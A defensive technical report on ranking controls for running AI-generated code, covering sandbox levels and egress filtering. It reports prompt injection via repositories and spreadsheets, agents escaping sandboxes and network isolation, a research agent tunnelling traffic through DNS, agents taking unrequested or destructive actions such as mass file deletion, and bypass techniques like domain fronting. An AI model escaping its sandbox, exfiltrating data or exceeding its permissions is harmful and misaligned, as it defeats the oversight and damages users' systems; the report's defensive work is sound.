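# Prioritising controls for running AI-generated code on a limited budget

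## How generated code comes to run, and what can go wrong

Many products now run code that a language model wrote a moment earlier, often before anyone has read it. For example, a model might write Python to draw a chart for a customer, or shell commands to run tests when a developer asks for a bug fix. This AI-generated code can delete files, leak passwords or run up a bill. Defences against these harms cost money, slow the product down or make it less convenient to use, so a team on a small budget has to decide which to put in place first.

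Two settings serve as running examples. One is a company's hosted data-analysis feature. Customers upload spreadsheets and ask questions about them, and a model answers by writing and running code on the company's servers. The other is a coding agent that reads a project, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's laptop.

### From prompt to effect

A model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, sends it prompts, carries out its requests and runs its code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working directory and the user's message. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command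 in a given directory. If it returns a shell command, the harness runs the command on the machine, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The hosted feature follows the same loop on the provider's machines. *Code execution tool*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes one such service. The customer uploads a file, the model writes a Python script, and Anthropic's servers run the script in a container (a walled-off Linux environment) and return the result. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a similar service, in which the model can keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works. The service may therefore run several programs that no person has seen to answer one question about a spreadsheet.

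The operating system treats a running program the same way whether a model or a person wrote it, and the program's privileges depend on the account it runs under. Generated code is arbitrary Python, and *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) notes that running it "confers the privileges of the execution environment". On the laptop, those are usually the developer's own privileges. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes the same point about coding agents in general. In the security documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic acknowledges that in the mode that asks for permission, the agent's file tools prompt the developer before they touch anything outside the project folder, but a shell command that the developer approves "can still write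 anywhere your user account can".

In the hosted setting, the company decides what the code can reach, and these limits vary widely. Anthropic's container has no internet access, one processor and 5 GiB each of memory and disk. QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution* describes a feature that runs the generated Python in the same process as the product's server. A customer might not notice the difference between the two.

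### Three sources of bad code

The most ordinary source of problems is model error. Nobody intends harm, but the model misreads the task or calls a function that does not exist. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a badly worded request alone can cause a dangerous action.

A hostile user deliberately asks for harmful code. Such users matter most for the hosted feature, where anyone with an account can type a request and the company bears the damage. On the laptop, the user is the developer, who rarely has reason to attack their own machine.

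In a prompt injection attack, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them. (Chhabra and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and call an attack by the user *direct*; this report treats attacks by a hostile user separately.) Rashidi (2026) explains in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that this happens because a model processes a user's instruction, a web page and a tool's output as the same kind of token, and nothing in its architecture separates commands from data. On the laptop, the hidden text may be in a repository, a pull request or a configuration file for the agent. In the hosted feature, it may be in a spreadsheet that an honest customer received from somebody else.

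Prompt injection looks rare in ordinary material, but a single poisoned file can succeed if the model reading it is susceptible. Researchers at the security firm Radware and the Technion searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for hidden text addressed to AI systems. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* reports that, of 2,281 cases, about two thirds came from teams leaving notes for their own agents and only 43 were malicious. When the researchers replayed those 43 against five models, four never complied, while a small, fast model followed 8. The security vendor Ox Security found a higher share among MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent) that it had already flagged as suspicious. Of these, 22% contained prompt injection or the related trick of tool poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

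A defender does not need to know where harmful code came from to stop it, because the same code has the same effect whoever prompted it. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a generated flight-booking program that calls a non-existent tool and contains an endless loop. The paper labels the loop an attack, but a model could write the same line by mistake, and a time limit would stop it in either case. Rashidi argues more generally that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the layer that executes actions blocks the harmful one, while even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing is blocked. The source does affect how often bad code appears and how persistent the attempts are, so it matters when a team estimates likelihoods.

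### Four vulnerability classes

Since the source can stay unknown, it makes more sense to sort the risks by the harm done. There are four vulnerability classes.

Host compromise means that generated code gains control of the machine or account outside its workspace, the directory set aside for its work. This can happen at once or through a file that runs later. In NVIDIA's laptop example, code writes a line into `~/.zshrc`, a file that the shell executes automatically, and the attacker's command then runs outside the agent. In the hosted feature, a program can break out of its container onto the server beneath. Rashidi cites a flaw in runc, a widely used container runtime, that let a specially built container reach the host's files until a patch fixed it. If a feature runs generated code without a container, the code doesn't need to break out, as a vulnerability in the data-analysis library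 PandasAI showed.

Exfiltration means sending data or credentials to a party that should not have them. The class also includes remote control over the same connections, because an attacker who can receive data from a machine can often send commands back. For the laptop case, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to credential theft and a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine opens and the attacker uses to type commands. In the hosted feature, a hidden instruction in a supplier's spreadsheet could make the generated code post the customer's figures to an outside address. A hostile customer could more simply ask for code that prints the server's environment variables, then read the company's database password in the reply.

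Exfiltration should be its own class because it can happen without any host compromise. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents inside small virtual machines and keeps the real credentials in a proxy outside them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw, patched on 30 November 2026, through which a changed third-party add-on could cause credentials to go to destinations the developer had never approved, without anything escaping from the virtual machine. The researcher who found the flaw demonstrated it with a test credential, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

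Resource exhaustion happens when code uses up processor time, memory, disk, processes or money, by accident or on purpose. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes an agent that, while working on security puzzles, wrote code to put every six-character ASCII string into a list. The server ran it, and the container ran out of memory and crashed. Using only the 95 printable characters, there are about 735 billion such strings, which would fill more than four terabytes at six bytes each. On a laptop without a memory limit, the same code could freeze the machine and cause unsaved work to be lost. QDash, a hosted service, stops generated code after five seconds but sets no memory cap, because the cap would also apply to the server, which shares the process. A program that uses too much memory could therefore bring down the service for every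 customer. Hostile users can do this deliberately, and *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025) tests hosted code interpreters with prompts that target processor time, memory and disk.

A harmful authorised action is a damaging action that the granted permissions allow. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test copy of a project, and the copy contained folder links that pointed back to the originals. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script, with a safeguard that covered the links but not the folders nested below them. The account rests on one post, which has since been deleted, but the mechanism is plausible. The developer's account had permission to delete those files, so the operating system did not block the deletion. The same thing happens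 in the hosted feature when a customer connects a database with write access and asks for duplicates to be removed, and the generated query deletes the wrong rows.

Agents can take such actions without an attacker, and not only in freak accidents. Rashidi reviews an experiment of roughly 7,500 runs that measured how often coding agents took steps nobody had requested. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the experimenters removed the sentence stating what the agent had authority to do.

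The classes can also occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got around their network isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It still helps to treat the classes separately when ranking controls, because a control that prevents one may have no effect on another.

### Wrong results and insecure code

A fifth problem, separate from the other four, is that generated code may run without incident but give a wrong answer, or work now but carry a security flaw into a later product release. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* describes how a program for electricity grids can analyse the wrong network, return a number that matches the expected one, and contribute to an incorrect operating decision. On security, Rashidi cites a benchmark of 105 programming tasks built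 from real historical vulnerabilities, in which the best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

None of the controls listed at the end of this section removes the problem of incorrect code. A program that computes the wrong average stays in its workspace, contacts no other system, uses little memory, asks for no unusual permission and contains no dangerous command for an automatic check to catch. Approving the command "run analysis.py" lets the script run but doesn't check its arithmetic. The harm comes later, when somebody relies on the result or deploys the code. The remedies are tests and code review, which are usually paid for from a different budget. NVIDIA's guidance also excludes inaccurate output, treating it as the user's responsibility.

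Leaving a risk out of the ranking also makes practical sense if no control changes it much. Such a risk adds about the same amount to the total risk whichever controls a team picks, so it cannot change the order of the controls, even if it is the largest risk the team has.

### Removing a class and reducing it

A control removes a class when no code can cause the harm while the control is working. It reduces a class when it stops only some of the code that could cause the harm.

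Claude Code has two controls against unwanted downloads and uploads: command rules and a sandbox that isolates the network. A developer can add a rule that denies `curl`, a command for transferring data over the network, but Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the command as written. A short Python script could open the same connection without containing the word `curl`. Anthropic recommends the sandbox's network isolation for enforcement that does not depend on the command's text. NVIDIA explains that command rules are weak because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see what the resulting process launches afterwards.

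Denylists, which block specific commands, often fail in practice. Rashidi reports a study that collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub, used a language model to propose ways around them, and tested each bypass in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

The distinction matters most against an attacker who can try again. Suppose a check stops 95% of independent malicious attempts. Over twenty attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) covers an experiment in which researchers trained small models to resist prompt injection. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded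 on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen because they were known to be vulnerable. This kind of training clearly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Written instructions to the model belong in the same category. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) cites a study in which stronger security prompts cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 19.48% to 2.60%, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 46.88% of the time. It also describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS, despite explicit instructions against destructive actions.

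A control that only reduces a class of problem can still be worth paying for, especially against model error, because accidents don't target the gaps it leaves as an attacker would. Removing a class entirely depends on a boundary, which can fail, as the runc flaw shows, and which covers only the routes it was built for. Cutting off the network, for example, doesn't prevent a password from being printed in the reply to a hostile customer.

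### The controls

Sandboxing restricts which files, processes and kernel functions (services provided by the core of the operating system) the code can reach. Egress restriction lets the code contact only the outside addresses on an approved list, called an allowlist. Resource limits cap the time, memory, disk space, processes and money the code can use. Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the harness carries it out. Per-execution code checks, the alternative to weigh against limits on the environment, automatically inspect each piece of code or command before it runs.

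The sections that follow fill in the grid below, marking for each control whether it removes a class, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

| Control | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | | | | |
| Egress restriction | | | | |
| Resource limits | | | | |
| Human confirmation | | | | |
| Per-execution code checks | | | | |

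## Sandboxing: limiting what the code can reach on the machine

A program can do very little without the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, it makes a request called a system call, which the kernel either carries out or refuses. Sandboxes control these requests. The simplest restrict which requests the machine's own kernel will accept. Stronger ones put a second kernel between the generated code and the host, the machine everything runs on.

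### Four levels of isolation

The lightest option is a process sandbox. The harness starts each command with a list of folders the command may read and write, and the host's kernel enforces that list on the command and everything it launches. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes one such tool, sandbox-runtime, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and `sandbox-exec` on macOS. The developer edits a settings file and doesn't need to build a software image. However, the generated code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so an attacker can escape through a gap in the rules or a flaw in that kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents another process sandbox for Linux and explicitly excludes kernel flaws from what the sandbox defends against.

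A container gives the code its own view of the files, processes and network. It starts from an image, a package of the programs and libraries the code needs. The container shares the host's kernel, so to escape, an attacker has to break either that kernel or the container runtime, the program that sets the container up. The runc flaw mentioned earlier was in the runtime. Anthropic says a container's strength depends on how it is set up. Docker's default settings block about 44 system calls. A hardened configuration blocks more, removes administrator privileges, makes the container's system files read-only and runs the code as an ordinary user. Someone on the team has to choose these options, check that the product still works with them and keep the image up to date.

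gVisor, which Google develops, is a userspace kernel: an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel. The generated code runs in a container, but its system calls go to gVisor, which handles most of them itself. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and even then has only limited access to the host's kernel. A team that already uses Docker can add gVisor by installing its runtime and changing a few lines of configuration. The drawback is compatibility, since gVisor doesn't implement every kernel function and programs that depend on a missing one will fail.

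A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has few simulated devices. The generated code uses its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features isolate the guest from the host, so a flaw in the guest kernel doesn't directly compromise the host. To escape, an attacker normally has to compromise the host program that runs the virtual machine and simulates its devices. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the quality of that program.

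MicroVMs also take more work to set up, particularly on a laptop, where the developer wants the agent to have the usual tools and files. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of whether ordinary development tasks work. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own product, each passed 19. SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The products have different purposes, so a low score doesn't make a product a bad sandbox, but developers can expect some everyday tasks to need a workaround with any of them.

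The table below compares the sandboxing options' start-up times and ratings. The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, except for the upper limit for Firecracker, a widely used microVM engine. That limit and the ratings come from Anthropic, which doesn't explain how it arrived at them. Wang works for the company that makes Sandlock, so Sandlock's very low start-up time needs independent confirmation.

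| Level | Kernel the code talks to | Start-up | Slowdown while running | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | About 6 ms (Sandlock) or 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Very low | Low |
| Container (Docker) | The host's | About 300 ms | Low | Medium |
| Userspace kernel (gVisor) | gVisor | About 200 ms | None for pure computation, about 2× for simple system calls, up to 10–200× for opening and closing many files | Medium |
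| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own guest kernel | About 100 ms, and under 125 ms | High | Medium to high |

Stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. On these figures, a Firecracker microVM is ready in about a third of the time a Docker container takes. How often the product starts a new sandbox matters more. Wang and Zheng point out that a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At thirty commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would add nine seconds of waiting, compared with about a fifth of a second with Sandlock. A team can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but files and running processes then carry over from one command to the next.

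How much gVisor slows code down depends on what the code does. It hardly affects a script that computes averages over a customer's spreadsheet, because the script opens a few files and then mostly calculates. It is slowest with work that opens thousands of small files, such as a coding agent installing packages and running a test suite. gVisor could therefore suit the hosted data-analysis feature but be frustratingly slow for a developer using a coding agent.

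For the hosted feature, loading libraries usually takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK) when the server did not yet hold the image. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Even with an image already on the machine, importing one of the packages from disk took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of memory with the package already loaded, reduced that to 0.29–0.42 seconds. By comparison, the difference between a container and a microVM is minor, at a tenth or two of a second. A team worried about response times should prepare its images and snapshots before it gives up a stronger engine.

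Preparing a sandbox image is hard because nobody knows in advance which packages the code will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first step. If the sandbox has no network access, the code can't download a missing package, so the team has to install a wide range of packages in the image beforehand or accept that some requests will fail.

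### Five products on one machine

The level of isolation describes an engine's design. A team installs a product, which comes with particular settings and a particular version of the engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on a single Linux server, each with its default settings. They took six measurements:

- how much of the kernel the code could reach
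- which details of the host leaked into the sandbox
- which extra protective layers an operator could add
- which vulnerabilities the engine had had
- how promptly fixes reached the product
- whether the engine's developers test it continuously with automatically generated input, a practice called fuzzing

They deliberately gave no overall ranking, because operators weigh these things differently.

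The first measurement is how many of 14 selected kernel functions, devices and settings the code could reach from inside the sandbox. Each of the 14 is linked to a family of past attacks. The table's last column gives the age of the engine version each product installed in late May 2026.

| Product | Engine | Reachable, out of 14 | Age of the pinned engine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor (userspace kernel) | 5 | Current |
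| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 7 | 399 days if self-hosted, unknown for the cloud service |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 11 | Current |
| daytona | runc (container) | 11 | Current |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 12 | At least 471 days |

A function counts as reachable if the request gets through to the part of the kernel that handles it. An attack also needs an unpatched flaw in that part, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that its success depends on the version of the kernel inside the sandbox and on other restrictions around it. It also matters which kernel the code reaches. microsandbox and daytona both score 11, but code in daytona reaches the host's own kernel, while code in microsandbox reaches a guest kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

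A low count of reachable functions does not guarantee safety, because it measures only how many places could contain a flaw, not how many flaws there are. Firecracker permits its own process only 55 system calls, the tightest limit that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could read in any of the five products. In 2026, its developers published two vulnerabilities that could let a guest affect the host. Both were in functions that Firecracker needs to work, so no filter would have helped.

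Published vulnerabilities are also an imperfect guide. Over the 24 months to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted four escape vulnerabilities in runc, two in Firecracker, one in Cloud Hypervisor and none in gVisor. libkrun had no published vulnerabilities of any kind, but its developers run no public fuzzing and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it, so the zero may mean that nobody has looked. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same period. Most of these don't allow an escape, but process sandboxes and containers rely directly on that kernel.

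Patching made more difference than the choice of engine. arrakis stayed on an old version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, and two of the serious flaws fixed in that time, one of them a possible escape, remained open in arrakis. Self-hosted e2b still lacked a Firecracker fix for a possible escape at least 44 days after the fix was released. In both cases the engine's developers published the fix on the day they announced the flaw, so the delay came entirely from the product. daytona has the weakest isolation of the five, yet its default installation contained every runc fix from the period. A customer of e2b's cloud service can't tell which version it runs.

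Unpatched flaws are a practical concern because agents can use them. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark Marchand and colleagues published in March 2026, showed that language models can break out of containers in which the researchers have planted a vulnerability. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had used a flaw in the Linux kernel to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, but a virtual machine stays vulnerable until someone updates its image.

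Poor configuration can remove a sandbox engine's protections or leave them unused. daytona starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's default filter on system calls. An operator cannot add five of the seven extra protective layers in the comparison without changing daytona's source code. runc supports all seven, so this limitation comes from daytona's choices and is little evidence about containers in general. arrakis has the same problem at a higher level of isolation. Its default image gives the code access to a device that the other microVM products do not expose, which is part of the reason a microVM product has the highest count in the table.

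This is fairly good news for a small team, because an update schedule and a review of the default settings cost much less than moving to a different engine. But the team should check that the comparison matches their situation before relying on it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered one organisation running untrusted code on its own servers. They ran no attacks and did not test whether one customer's code could reach another customer's, which is a central worry for the hosted data-analysis feature.

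### Files that run later

An attacker doesn't need to defeat the engine if the code can leave something behind that will run outside the sandbox. The code can write a file that the rules allow, and a program with the user's full privileges can later open it and run the instructions in it. This doesn't require a kernel flaw, and a microVM with a shared folder is as exposed to it as a process sandbox. Rules on file writes therefore matter as much as the engine. NVIDIA treats them as mandatory but only recommends a separate kernel.

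Some of these files lie outside the workspace, including the shell start-up file from the earlier example, personal copies of programs in a user's folders, and the settings files of common tools such as Git, where a changed address can redirect sensitive data. A rule that limits writing to the workspace protects all of them. NVIDIA recommends that a company also forbid changes to the most sensitive files outright, so that a developer can't accidentally allow them by clicking "approve".

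Other dangerous files sit inside the workspace, where the agent needs permission to write. Coding agents read configuration files from the project folder, and some of these contain instructions that steer the agent in later sessions. Others define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically on events such as the user submitting a prompt. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, because many harnesses confine only the commands that the model requests. A changed hook that gets into the project's shared repository can affect everyone who downloads the project. NVIDIA therefore advises blocking the agent from changing any agent configuration file, wherever it is, with no option to approve an exception. Developers who want to change one edit it by hand.

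This weakness has turned up in widely used products. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that leading coding agents were vulnerable to sandbox escapes. The article also raised the problem of a program that runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and reads what the agent has written.

A list of protected files can miss one, so it also helps to move more of the work inside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends running the whole code editor there, together with everything it starts, so that hooks run under the same limits as the agent's commands. The project's own code needs the same limits, because the developer will eventually run what the agent wrote. If the developer runs tests in an ordinary terminal, the generated code runs with full privileges even though the agent was sandboxed. Running builds and tests inside the sandbox until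 somebody has reviewed the changes closes most of that gap, though it is somewhat inconvenient.

The hosted feature is easier to sandbox, because only the chart or table from a customer's session needs to be kept. Anthropic describes workspaces that exist only in memory and disappear when the container stops. If every session starts from a clean image, nothing that one customer's code leaves behind can run in another customer's session. The company's own server still has to read the results, and it should treat them as untrusted data. It can display a table, but it shouldn't execute anything that arrives with it.

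### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox can keep code away from private files, but the code must be able to read the material it works on. On the laptop, a rule against reading outside the workspace protects SSH keys (the files that log a developer in to other machines) and cloud credentials in the home folder. It doesn't protect a password stored in the project, and Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a source folder can expose one. In the hosted feature, the sandbox must contain the customer's spreadsheet so the code can analyse it. The network rules determine whether that data can leave, and sandboxing alone reduces exfiltration but doesn't prevent it.

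Isolation does not stop code from using too much memory or processor time. A container without a memory cap can use up all the memory on its server. A microVM gets a fixed amount of memory when it starts, but that is a built-in resource limit, separate from its isolation.

Whether a sandbox prevents a harmful authorised action depends on where the damage would fall. In the earlier case of the 48,218 deleted files, a sandbox that allowed writing only inside the test copy should have blocked the deletions, because the originals lay elsewhere. It would still have let the agent delete the test copy. To protect files inside the workspace, a team can send the code's changes to a separate layer, which the developer inspects and then applies or discards. Anthropic suggests this arrangement, and Wang and Zheng built it into Sandlock. It makes mistakes with files reversible, but it doesn't protect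 a database or an outside service that the code reaches through an approved connection.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues studied such connections in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (February 2026). In the usual design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which agents call outside tools, the model requests one tool at a time and reads each result. In a newer design, the model writes a single program that calls all the tools it needs, and the program runs in a sandbox. The study found that the newer design finished tasks faster and used far fewer tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), with results of similar quality on most tasks. The researchers then tested the newer design against malicious tools.

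They built a server with tools for looking up people in a database and managing which doors those people could open. In each of four attacks, they tampered with one part of the server and gave the agent an ordinary request:

- In the first, the agent reversed the condition in a query, returned the wrong people and reported success.
- In the second, the generated program kept failing, and the agent kept rewriting it without end.
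- In the third, the agent was asked which doors one employee could open and answered with another employee's.
- In the fourth, it created an administrator account that nobody had requested and gave that account access to everything.

All four attacks worked on the newer design without leaving the sandbox. The programs called tools they had permission to call. A microVM would not have prevented the fourth attack, a harmful authorised action, because the database was outside the sandbox and the agent had a legitimate way to change it. The endless rewriting is a form of resource exhaustion. It took place partly in the harness, so a time limit on each program would not have ended it, although a limit on the number of attempts would have. The two wrong answers fall under the problem of incorrect results, which this report does not rank.

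The study does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed today. Felendler and colleagues constructed the four cases by hand and ran them on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both well behind current ones. They attribute the failures to the design because both models behaved alike, but two models from one company are weak evidence for that. A newer model might notice the suspicious text more often. The sandbox's limitation is easier to establish because it follows from how sandboxes work. The boundary controls which tools the code can reach, but the kernel cannot distinguish a harmful call to a permitted tool from a useful one.

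The practical remedy is to give the code fewer permissions. If the hosted feature only answers questions about a customer's database, the company can connect it through a read-only account, so that no generated query can delete a row. A feature that has to change the data needs write access, and the sandbox doesn't reduce the risk that it will delete or change the wrong rows.

| Control | Host compromise | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion | Harmful authorised action |
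|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Removes, while the engine holds and if the write rules cover every file that later runs outside | Reduces: hides files outside the workspace | Unchanged | Reduces: protects files outside the workspace, but not data the code may change |

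## Egress restriction: limiting where the code can connect

A sandbox has to hold the data the code works on, so a separate control must limit where that data can be sent. Without one, generated code can usually connect to any address on the internet. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined two agent systems, and both let agents run arbitrary code with outbound network access.

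Egress restriction, also called default-deny egress, reverses this default by blocking every connection that isn't on an allowlist. If the allowlist is empty, the code has no network access.

### Where the filter sits

The filter has to run somewhere the generated code can't change it. Setting the `HTTP_PROXY` environment variable is not enough on its own, because it doesn't block any traffic. It sets the proxy (a server that forwards requests) that programs should use for web traffic, but hostile code can ignore it. Anthropic notes that curl, pip, npm and git follow this setting, but that the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores it by default.

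A sound set-up first removes every route except the proxy, so code that ignores the proxy can't connect. In Anthropic's version for containers, the container starts with no network, the proxy runs on the host, and a local socket connects the two. A microVM can work the same way, with no network card and one private channel to the host. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a variant from the cloud company Vercel. A firewall on the host redirects all ordinary connections through itself, so programs need no proxy settings. Even code with full administrator rights inside the microVM can't switch the firewall off.

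Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, sets out the checks in detail for an open-source microVM sandbox. Suppose the code wants to download a package from `pypi.org`, the main Python registry, which is on the allowlist:

1. The request travels over the private channel to the proxy on the host.
2. The proxy compares the host name and port with the allowlist.
3. The proxy looks up the numeric address behind the name and refuses it if it belongs to a private network or to the host itself.
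4. A separate program, out of the agent's reach, applies any further policy and signs a record of the decision.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so nobody can point the name somewhere else in between.
6. The proxy reads the opening message of the encrypted connection and forwards nothing unless that message names the same host.

If the host isn't on the list, the proxy can hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow it, a form of human confirmation. Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks pass, but these are the project's own tests of a first version.

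### Addresses, ports and host names

The simplest filters match IP addresses and ports. They work well for systems with fixed addresses, such as a database on a company network, and for traffic other than web requests. Docker Sandboxes, for example, sends web traffic through a proxy on the host, requires an explicit address and port for other TCP connections, and blocks UDP and ICMP traffic. Docker's description of this setup appears in @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*.

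Rules based on IP addresses work poorly for public services, because the addresses change and one address may serve many unrelated sites. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore calls for rules based on host names in its design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines).

Encryption limits what such a rule can check. Most web traffic uses TLS, which hides the request from the proxy. The proxy can usually still read the host name because the client's opening message includes it (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026). A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name as well, and Ghosh's proxy refuses connections that use it. Anthropic warns about domain fronting, in which code names an allowed host in the opening message and then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work when the same provider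 serves both.

A stricter proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes how an AI model was trained, reports using a proxy whose rules can match the path and the HTTP method (whether a request fetches or submits something) as well as the host. The team has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept its connections, and Anthropic notes that managing certificates adds complexity.

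### Name lookups and the metadata address

Before a program connects to a named host, it looks up the host's address through a DNS server. That lookup can carry data out even if the program never makes the connection. An attacker who owns a domain controls the server that answers lookups for it. If the code looks up a name with a password encoded in front of that domain, the password reaches the attacker's server.

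Docker Sandboxes had this gap. It applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded every name lookup without checking the list, according to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0. The problem has also occurred without an attacker. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent hid its traffic in DNS lookups and so contacted a chatbot outside its training sandbox.

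The filter also has to cover DNS lookups. NVIDIA recommends restricting them to designated, trusted servers. Ghosh's microVM can't make lookups itself. The proxy makes them, and it looks up an unlisted name only after someone has allowed the connection.

A rule about "the internet" can also miss the metadata address, `169.254.169.254`, which a program on a cloud machine can contact to learn about that machine. The response may include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* mentions a 2025 finding by Sonrai Security that code in Amazon's sandboxed interpreter could obtain credentials this way. Blocking this address is one of the most urgent rules for the hosted data-analysis feature. Ghosh's proxy blocks it and all private addresses regardless of the allowlist, because someone could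 make an allowed name point to one of them.

A small team can test these restrictions in a few minutes. From inside the sandbox, connecting to an unlisted site, looking up an unlisted name and requesting the metadata address should all fail. The team should repeat the test after restarts and updates. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes ICMP egress restriction bypass after daemon restart* (2026) describes a block that worked when Docker created a network but disappeared when Docker restarted.

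### One stolen key on three networks

In August 2026, OSV's *Malicious code in @zzzgenesis00/docker-api-client (npm)* (2026) recorded a harmful package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. npm runs the package's script automatically during installation. The script looks for SSH keys, browser profiles and cryptocurrency wallets, collects secrets from environment variables, and sends the results to the messaging service Telegram. If a coding agent installs the package in a sandbox that hides the developer's home folder but has a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, in an environment variable, the script could still send that key to Telegram unless the sandbox blocks the connection.

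On an open network, the key is sent out during the installation, so revoking it afterwards may be too late. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers at Stony Brook University published container images containing decoy keys. In the first round, the fastest use of an AWS key came 7.86 seconds after publication, and the median was 51 seconds. Automated scanners search for keys exposed in public like these. A thief who receives a key privately may take longer to use it, but a defender can't rely on that.

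If the allowlist includes npm but not Telegram, the package still installs and the script still reads the key. However, the proxy refuses the connection to Telegram, so the key stays in the sandbox, and the logged refusal gives the developer a reason to investigate. This protection depends on which addresses are on the list. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, allows Telegram's address for its operations agents. If one of those agents could read the key, the same package could send it out.

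With no network, npm can't download the package, so the installation fails. If the team had installed the package while building the sandbox's image, the script would have run then, probably on a machine with internet access. Image builds therefore shouldn't have real keys in their environment.

The allowlist also stops an attacker from taking remote control through a reverse shell, which has to connect to the attacker's machine, and that machine isn't on the list. NVIDIA treats egress control as mandatory for coding agents because it blocks both exfiltration and reverse shells unless the attacker has an additional exploit.

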